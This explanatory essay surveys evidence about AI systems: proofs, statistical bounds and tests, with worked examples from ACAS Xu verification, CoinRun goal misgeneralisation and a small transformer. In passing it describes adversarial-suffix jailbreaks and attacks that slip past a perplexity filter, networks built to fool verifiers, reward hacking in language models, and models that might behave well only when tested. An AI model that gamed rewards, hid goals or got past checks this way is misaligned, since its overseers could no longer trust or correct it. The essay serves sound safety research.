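# Proofs, statistical certificates and tests as evidence about AI systems

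## What an assurance claim says, and the three kinds of evidence for it

In engineering, assurance is the evidence and argument offered to justify confidence in a claim about a system. Engineers of safety-critical machines usually assemble it into a safety case. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe a safety case as documented evidence together with a structured chain of arguments. They note that traditional assurance requires engineers to know in advance most of what affects safety.

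Engineers lack that knowledge for most current AI systems because these systems are learned rather than written as rules. A training procedure adjusts a system's numerical parameters, often billions of them, until it does well on a large set of examples, and a reader cannot tell from the finished parameters how the system will treat a new input. Evidence that it is safe has to come from a mathematical proof, from statistics on a sample of its behaviour, or from people who search for failures. How much can each of these establish when conditions differ from those examined? Could any of them support a claim about what a system is trying to do?

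### Three claims about one chatbot

A developer who wants a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests first needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. If x is a prompt and f(x) is the chatbot's reply, the specification φ(x, f(x)) is the statement "if x asks for dangerous help, f(x) gives none". No formula defines "dangerous", so a person or another model has to judge each case.

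The strongest claim covers every prompt in a stated set X:

for every x in X, φ(x, f(x)) holds.

When X is large, only a proof can support this. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), there are more than 10⁸⁹ possible strings of 20 tokens, too many to test. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proves a claim of this form for a filter that screens prompts before a chatbot answers them. Attackers had found that adding a string of gibberish to the end of a dangerous request could get it past a model's safeguards. The filter, called erase-and-check, runs a classifier on the whole prompt, then erases up to d tokens one at a time from the end, running the classifier again after each erasure. It flags the prompt if the classifier flags any version. If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the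 end of a request P, one of the versions it checks is P itself. So whenever the classifier flags P on its own, the filter flags P with any suffix of up to d tokens. The proof doesn't require any analysis of the neural network inside the classifier.

It also gives no protection against an attacker who rewords the request or adds d + 1 tokens, or when the classifier misses the original request. A larger X takes more computation to cover. If the attacker can scatter d tokens anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, the number of versions to check grows as nᵈ. A proof also does not check whether the specification itself is right. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference on AI safety with participants from 11 countries, therefore separates verification, which compares a system with its specification, from validation, which addresses the question "did I build the right system?"

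A statistical claim gives up "every" and bounds a rate:

with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that φ(x, f(x)) fails, for x drawn from D, is at most ε.

Here D is the sampling distribution, meaning the source of the prompts and the probability of each. It might be last month's user prompts, each equally likely. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) states its target guarantee in the same form, with D as the distribution of the system's inputs in operation.

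Suppose evaluators draw 3,000 prompts independently from D and the chatbot fails on none. If its true failure rate were r, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops below 5% once r exceeds about 0.1%, so the evaluators may report ε = 0.1% at a confidence level of 95%. This means that if they repeated the procedure on many fresh samples, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be true. The confidence level is not the probability that this particular bound is true. The calculation assumes independent draws, but some methods need only exchangeable data, whose joint probability stays the same in any order.

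At a million prompts a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means a thousand failures a day. The bound doesn't identify which prompts fail, and they may all concern one poison. It also doesn't cover an attacker, who picks prompts instead of drawing them from D. If a trick works every time but the prompts that use it make up only a billionth of D, it adds almost nothing to the failure rate.

The most modest claim is a record:

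testers T, with effort B, tried prompts x₁, …, xₘ and found the failures F.

One entry in F refutes the universal claim for any X that contains that prompt. An empty F establishes only that the chatbot passed on those m prompts. It gives no ε, because the testers devised the prompts themselves instead of sampling them from D. Such a record can also go out of date as new attacks appear. Kumar and colleagues recount that one early defence against gibberish suffixes flagged prompts whose text looked too improbable to be natural language. Researchers then built attacks that generate natural-looking text, and these got past it. Tests can, however, catch failures that nobody had thought to put in a specification.

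In practice, the kinds of evidence overlap. A statistical certificate is itself a theorem applied to a sample, as the arithmetic with 3,000 prompts shows. Kumar and colleagues also combine a theorem with sampling in their headline result, that their filter certifiably detects 92% of harmful prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The theorem guarantees that the filter detects harmful prompts with these suffixes at least as often as its classifier detects the same prompts without them. The researchers had to estimate the classifier's accuracy because the classifier was the language model Llama 2, whose answers vary from run to run. They sampled 60,000 times from a fixed list of harmful prompts, enough to put the error below one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. The filter also let through 97% of harmless prompts, but this is an ordinary test result with no guarantee.

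Specialists broadly agree on how to rank the kinds by strength. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) puts formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, at the top, as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It also concludes that existing methods could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable models of the day. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and others in the field, gives the same order with more detail. Proofs cover the worst case, but they scale badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. Probabilistic guarantees suit complex systems better, but they can miss rare events and easily fail when the distribution of inputs shifts. Testing carries no formal guarantee, but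 the participants still called it crucial. Bensalem and colleagues rank a deterministic guarantee (no failures) first, then a probabilistic one (no failures, with a certain probability), then a statistical one, where the bound itself may be wrong with probability δ. They consider the deterministic kind infeasible in practice for learned systems in uncertain environments.

All these rankings order claims by how much follows if the assumptions hold, not by how likely the assumptions are to hold in real use. A weaker claim can easily rest on assumptions that are more likely to hold.

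### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people gathered evidence about a system and those in which they use it. It takes several forms, which weaken the three claims in different ways.

The inputs may change while the right answer to each stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that developers train on daytime images and then use at night. For the chatbot, users might begin to write in a language that was rare in D. The statistical bound then no longer applies. A proof still holds for any new prompt inside X but guarantees nothing about prompts outside it. Developers of autonomous vehicles try to limit the problem by defining an operational design domain, the conditions under which their safety claims apply. For a traffic-sign detector built for Europe, a Chinese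 sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign lies inside it but may still be almost absent from the training data, so the evidence may not cover everything the system meets even within the domain.

Even a change in the proportions of inputs can invalidate a bound. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, lists this as label shift, in which the inputs in each class look the same as before but the shares of the classes change. Say the chatbot fails on 5% of dangerous requests and on nothing else. If 2% of prompts are dangerous, its overall failure rate is 0.1%. If malicious users raise that share to 20%, the rate rises to 1%, ten times the certified figure, even though the chatbot and the kinds of request haven't changed.

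In concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. A question about a common chemical may be harmless until someone publishes a way to make a poison from it. A proof remains valid for the old specification φ, but φ is no longer what anyone wants, and every sampled failure rate and test record is based on outdated grading. A monitor that looks only for unusual inputs will miss the change, because the prompts are the same as before.

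Finally, the system itself may change. Developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and the evidence about f then describes a program that is no longer in use. Even small, well-meant changes can matter. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Some proofs remain valid after such a change. The erase-and-check theorem holds for any classifier inside the filter, so a developer who replaces the classifier only has to measure the 92% again.

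### Behaviour, goals and the CoinRun experiment

The claims so far are behavioural, meaning that they concern what a system outputs or does. A goal claim concerns what a system is trying to achieve, and therefore what it would do in situations nobody has examined. If the developer could show that the chatbot is trying to keep people from harm, the evidence might also apply to new languages and new poisons. An older experiment, in which small networks played a simple video game, is still the standard illustration of why such a claim is hard to support.

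In CoinRun, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error towards actions that earn reward. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

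The agents picked up many coins in passing, so the raw score needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the agent's skill at avoiding monsters could explain the gap. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible to their agent and found that its reward barely changed.

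Langosco and colleagues call the reward that the designers specified, R, the intended objective, and the reward that the agent appears to pursue, R′, the behavioural objective. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy that scores well on R in training still acts competently under new conditions, but in a way that serves R′ and scores badly on R. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or acts at random. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level because the coin was always at the end. A statistical bound from a million more such levels, or a proof over all of them, would have been correct but would have applied equally to an agent that sought the coin and one that went right.

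Levels on which R and R′ differ can distinguish the two, and adding them to training also corrects it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. This remedy requires knowing which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of variety before deployment.

Even "go right" was a guess at first, since "go to the end wall" fitted the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested the two explanations by building levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Two parts of one system had learned different proxies (measurable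 stand-ins for what the designers cared about), so there may be no single answer to what the system is trying to do.

What a goal claim means depends on how "goal" is defined. Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour alone. A system has a goal in some setting if one can view its behaviour there as performing a task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that task. On this definition, a goal claim is about behaviour across a very wide set of situations, and better evidence means more varied situations. If a goal is instead whatever inside the system produces the behaviour, people would have to examine the system's internals. On either definition, good conduct in the situations examined does not determine which goal the system has, and this problem is worse when auditors search for goals a system may be hiding.

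Later work has reproduced the pattern in language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on mathematics questions whose right answer was always option A. Many of the models then chose A regardless of where the right answer was, sometimes after reaching the correct number in their written reasoning. Accuracy on shuffled options fell from 0.82 to 0.31 for Llama 3.1-8B, while some larger Qwen2.5 models largely kept their accuracy. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prepared a small model so that reinforcement learning on questions with one label cut its accuracy on identical questions with another label from 0.40 to zero. Both teams arranged the conditions for failure, so their results show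 that it can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

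## Proofs about aircraft collision-avoidance networks

A set of small neural networks for avoiding mid-air collisions has become a standard test case for proofs about learned systems. The networks belong to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of a new airborne collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers computed the best advice for a large grid of situations and stored it in a lookup table. The table is larger than two gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Unlike the table, which has a finite number of entries, the networks also give answers for all the points in between. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out that these simulations could not rule out faults at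 points nobody had simulated, and set out to prove properties of the networks instead.

The system uses seven quantities: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the drone's, the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The designers chose nine values for the time and five for the previous advice and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations, which leaves five inputs per network. Each network outputs five scores, for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system advises the option with the lowest score.

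Each network has six layers of 50 nodes between its inputs and outputs, and about 13,000 parameters. A node adds up the previous layer's outputs, each multiplied by a trained weight, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network is therefore a function made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, which makes exact proofs possible.

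### Two of the ten properties

Each of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested combines a box of inputs, meaning a range for each one, with a condition on the scores. The third concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. For every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

the scores must satisfy

s_COC > min(s_WL, s_WR, s_SL, s_SR),

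where s_COC is the score for clear of conflict and the others are the scores for the four turns. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, so a ψ close to π means that the two aircraft are flying in opposite directions. In plain words, the network never advises the drone to carry on as it is. Reluplex, the researchers' verification program, proved this for all 42 networks on which they tested it, in just under eight hours altogether.

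The eighth property failed. It concerns a single network, for aircraft that will stay vertically separated for another 100 seconds and a drone whose last advice was weak left. The intruder is behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction:

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200.

The network should then advise either clear of conflict or weak left again, so s_COC or s_WL must be the lowest of the five scores. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input in the box for which some other turn scored lower. The network disagreed with the lookup table on that input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining.

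The researchers tested 171 combinations of a property and a network. Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. The completed ones took about ten days of computing. All but one of the refutations concerned the second property, which failed for 35 of 36 networks. It requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advice and may continue a turn for that reason. The refutations were correct, but they showed that the engineers did not really want to enforce this property.

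### How a verifier covers infinitely many inputs

No verifier can try every point in a box. Most of the strongest current ones combine two techniques, bound propagation and branch-and-bound, and a network with one input and two ReLU nodes is enough to show how they work:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x from −1 to 1.

Suppose the property is that y is at most 1.5. This is true, since y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1, but the verifier has to establish it from the network alone. In its simplest form, bound propagation calculates lower and upper bounds on each node's value, one layer at a time. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU node outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5, because the calculation allows both nodes to reach 1 together, which cannot happen for any single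 x.

Branch-and-bound divides the box and repeats the calculation on each part. For x from 0 to 1, the first node outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second outputs 0, because −x is never positive, so y lies between 0 and 1. For x from −1 to 0, the nodes' outputs are reversed and the bounds on y are the same. The property holds on both halves, which together contain every input, so the proof is complete.

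The number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, a verifier might try to prove that the absolute values of n inputs, each from −1 to 1, add up to at most n + 0.5. Simple interval bounds let each input contribute up to 2 before its range is split at zero and up to 1 afterward. Leaving even one input unsplit raises the bound to n + 1, so the verifier has to split every input and check all 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 inputs.

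Tighter bounds can avoid many of these splits. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. For the first toy network this gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

without any split, because the x in one term cancels the x in the other. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the most recent competitions, relies on linear bounds of this kind. In a deep network the gaps between the lines and the true function add up from layer to layer, and the verifier may have to split after all.

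When a verifier splits on a node, it treats positive and negative inputs to that node as separate cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. They did so by translating into networks a classic logic problem in which true-or-false variables must satisfy a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements about the variables to be true. A single ReLU node can encode such a condition, because 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if at least one q is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every such logic problem quickly.

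Real cases are often much easier to verify than the worst case. Reluplex treats the network as a system of linear equations and lets individual nodes temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs them one at a time and splits only on a node that has needed five repairs. In the ACAS Xu tests, splitting on about a tenth of the nodes often settled all the others.

### Verifiers in 2026

Developers of these tools have competed annually since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later there were 13, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu benchmark now has 186 cases, because it applies the first four properties to all 45 networks. Three tools settled all of them, including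 the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved 139 and refuted 47, mostly within seconds.

The main track had 3,373 cases from 24 benchmarks. The organisers gave ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and took away 150 for a wrong answer. The six highest-ranked tools did as follows:

| Rank | Tool | Cases solved | Share solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
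| 2 | Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,991 | 59% | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,776 | 53% | 1 |

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some of these let only a single pixel vary. The type of network matters as well as its size. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had at most 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties. For a set of traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.8 million parameters, no tool proved any properties, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases.

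Wrong answers matter because a proof from a verifier is worth little unless the verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" is much harder to check, and the organisers usually don't know the right answer themselves. They generally count such a verdict as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a zero in the last column is a good test record but doesn't show that the tool is sound. For example, SobolBox estimates the range of the outputs by sampling inputs, and its own developer describes its "proved" verdicts as unsound, yet it gave 115 of them on ACAS Xu without a penalty. ACT reported all 200 vision-transformer properties as proved, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples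 and warn that the benchmark may fail to expose an unsound verifier.

Vibecheck raises the same issue in a new form, because its makers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It came second without a recorded error. A longer-term goal for Ladner and colleagues is to require every tool to output a proof that others can check, as users of proof assistants already do for ordinary software. It would then matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

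### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most of these proofs concern an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In the common double-precision format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0 if the computer works from left to right and 1 if it does the subtraction before adding the 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

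Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for a network computed in exact arithmetic but not for the same network once deployed. They also built networks to deceive verifiers. These networks behave well in exact arithmetic but differently in a particular computing environment, and they misled every verifier tested. More precise arithmetic inside the verifier doesn't help, because it would still be analysing the exact network rather than the deployed one. In an honestly trained network, rounding will usually matter only when two scores are almost equal. But a proof has to hold in those cases too, and a buyer may not know whether a network was honestly trained.

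Another weakness of Reluplex was that it did its own calculations in floating point. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and recalculated when it grew too large, but they say this did not guarantee soundness. The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. Here it includes the verifier and its arithmetic, as well as the hardware and software that run the network.

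The organisers of VNN-COMP also changed how they check counterexamples because of rounding. In earlier editions, they accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by no more than a small tolerance. This in effect enlarged the input box slightly, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample to it. Under the 2026 rule, the input must lie exactly inside the box, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the outputs violate the property exactly, any tool that reported a proof is penalised. If the outputs violate it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample gets its points and no other tool loses any. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic.

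Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known bound, as a way to narrow the gap. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, consider tools that analyse a network's program code, including its floating-point operations. Both approaches look more practical for a small network on a single type of aircraft processor than for a large model spread over many graphics chips.

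### From one piece of advice to a whole flight

The third property would still hold for every head-on encounter within the stated ranges even if such encounters became a thousand times more common. The proof does not cover encounters at a distance of 1,801 feet, which is outside those ranges.

The box for the third property is also small, though the inequalities don't make this obvious. The two aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so the distance between them passes through the box's 300-foot range in less than a sixth of a second. The system gives advice only once per second, so it may give none while they are inside the box. Even if it does, a collision is less than a second away, and in that time a strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 20 feet. The property also doesn't specify which way to turn. It is a sensible check for gross errors, but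 a network could pass it and still cause collisions.

To find out whether the aircraft collide, researchers have to analyse the closed loop, in which each piece of advice changes the flight path and the new positions become the network's next inputs. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) did this under assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows all advice exactly and immediately. They asked whether two aircraft that start more than 60,760 feet apart could come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude.

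One method rounds positions, headings and speeds to a grid before they reach the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on every one. The method then works backwards from each near-collision. It calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, keeps only the positions from which the network would have given the advice that leads to the near-collision, and repeats the step. If no positions remain before the aircraft are back at their starting distance of 60,760 feet apart, that near-collision cannot happen. If the chain reaches the starting distance, the rounded system has an unsafe path, and a finer grid helps to show whether the original system has one too.

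As Bak and Tran refined the grid, they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, led to collisions. When they restricted the drone's speed more tightly, they could prove the rounded system safe. Katz and colleagues had proved the third property for these same networks, so the system was unsafe even though the proofs about single outputs were correct.

The closed-loop proof establishes something far more useful, but it also assumes a model of the aircraft. If intruders turn or pilots respond late, the proof no longer applies. It also checks for collisions only once per second, although the researchers describe how to extend it to continuous time.

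### Why "harmful answer" has no input box

Each of these proofs starts from a region of inputs that someone could write down. For ACAS Xu, "directly ahead and approaching" becomes a few inequalities because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds. These inputs also have limited ranges, so proofs could in principle cover every situation for which the designers built the network. If they did, a claim about the network's goals would add no predictions about its behavior in those situations.

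A language model's input is a string of tokens, and nobody knows a set of inequalities that picks out the dangerous requests. Changing one word can make a harmless prompt dangerous, and two prompts with no words in common can be requests for the same poison. Harmful outputs are no easier to specify. An ACAS Xu property compares five scores from a single run of the network, but a chatbot's answer may take hundreds of runs, each of which adds a token to the input of the next. Whether the finished text is harmful depends on its meaning and on what a reader could do with it. The erase-and-check filter avoids having to specify all dangerous requests by defining its region through edits to a known request. Smoothing certificates, which use random variations of an input, also need a stated neighbourhood.

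The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP draws its boxes in an embedding space, where a language model represents each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. Its designers took sentences such as medical questions to a chatbot, generated rewordings of each one and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters had to put every point in the box into the right class. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 cases, proving the property in 418 and disproving it in 662. But the proofs don't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers. A new rewording may land outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

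*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related check to a complete language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, to certify that the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent an input change very slightly. The method needs a safety factor. Tests found some false certificates with a factor of 1.5 and none with a factor of 2, but the larger factor reduced the share of inputs certified for changes of up to 0.002 from 54% to 40%. Because the researchers chose the factor by testing, these certificates are weaker evidence than a proof from a sound verifier. The certified changes are also so small that they may not turn the input into any other text, and a model about to give a harmful answer would pass the check as long as its next token stayed the same.

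## Proofs built from the internal workings of a small transformer

The verifiers that prove properties of aircraft networks bound a network's arithmetic without using any explanation of how it reaches its advice, and the computation they need can grow exponentially. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten such proofs by first studying a network's weights to work out which algorithm it had learned, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They chose a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and made it small enough that they could also check every possible input.

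### How the network finds the largest number

The network receives a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The network has about 8,300 parameters and a single attention layer. This layer gives each number in the list a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of information about the numbers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points. On average, they were right on 99.92% of all lists.

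The researchers studied one network closely and then confirmed by measurement that the others worked the same way. The attention layer gives more weight to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 42 gets about 12 times the weight of 40. The layer then copies whatever it attends to into the output. A separate path straight from the last number in the list to the output contributes almost nothing.

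This account also indicates where the network might fail. When the network copies a number, that number's score reliably rises the most only if the number is above about 7. All four numbers are about 7 or lower in only about 0.01% of random lists, so the weakness hardly affects the average, but it could matter a great deal to someone who enters only small numbers.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

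Each proof establishes that the network's accuracy on lists drawn uniformly at random is at least b. The researchers calculate b from the network's weights. This number is never above the true accuracy, by a theorem that covers every network of this design. Since the theorem is short, they measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every list. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations, and for lists of ten numbers it would have to cover more than 10¹⁸ lists.

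Knowing how the parts of the network fit together makes most of these runs unnecessary. Take a list that contains 42, 17, 5 and, in last place, 9. A wrong answer wins if its score is higher than the score for 42. Because attention produces a weighted average, the sign of the difference between the two scores is the sign of a sum with one term for each number in the list. Let c be the part of the sum that comes from 42 and 9, and g(a) the term for any other number a. Then

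c + g(17) + g(5) = ½[c + 2g(17)] + ½[c + 2g(5)].

The brackets on the right belong to the lists with two 17s and with two 5s. If the wrong answer scores lower than the right one on both of those lists, both brackets are negative, so it must also score lower on the mixed list. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. Position also has a slight effect, so the proof assumes the worst possible order. The number of operations grows roughly as the cube of the range of numbers, however long the lists are. For this network it falls to about 34 million, and the proved accuracy falls to 95.3%.

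Still shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They treat all numbers well below the maximum alike and assume the worst copying behaviour found among them. They also take the worst case of each part of the network separately, even if those worst cases can't occur together. For example, if one part contributes y and another contributes −y, with y between 0 and 63, the total is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −63. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of underestimate by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimums, which raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

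| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three, moving averages first | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention and direct-path matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |
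| The same with a cruder bound on the resulting error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The researchers devised 102 proof strategies, 100 of which were of the shorter kind, and tested the approach on another 604 networks for lists of other lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be tighter when the simplified description of the attention step fitted the network better. An explanation that merely sounds right will therefore not produce a good bound, so the bound can be used to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use for interpretability research in general.

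These proofs bound average accuracy, unlike the aircraft proofs, which cover every point in a box. A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows failures on up to about 790,000 lists, although the network fails on only about 13,000. If users' lists came mainly from those 790,000, the proof would not guarantee any accuracy on them. The method extends to other input distributions, but someone has to specify the distribution and rerun the calculation.

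### Small errors that add up

The attention step depends on a product of four matrices. Nearly all of the product follows one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, and this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Replacing each of the four matrices with a simple approximation before multiplying would save work, but each replacement introduces a small error, and a proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became vacuous.

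For example, the sum of a hundred independent errors of +1 or −1 is typically about 10 in size, but a proof that cannot use their independence has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up across a network's layers. If so, the problem will be worse in deeper networks. The network they studied had one layer and lacked the feed-forward parts of an ordinary language model. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens.

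### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the project, mainly studies such arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a network's behaviour from its weights and treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason why they are connected. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Researchers could reach this figure with about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But a heuristic estimate, unlike a sound proof, can be badly wrong. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the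 estimate.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it uses the word for an estimate that never relies on the assumption that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose a crude analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred outputs but keep its estimate for all other inputs at 0 until there was a structural reason to change it. This looks perverse for an ordinary network, but it makes more sense for one that might behave well only when tested, because such a network would violate the assumption that sampling relies on.

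Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways of estimating the probability of outputs too rare to sample. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial sources of text, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. Each method had to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each source. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method got only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the event even once.

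Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for having searched. If the search makes an input a million times as likely as it was in the original source, each success on that input counts as a millionth of a success. The other two, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, can work without finding any successes. The better of these splits the numbers the model computes just before its output into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

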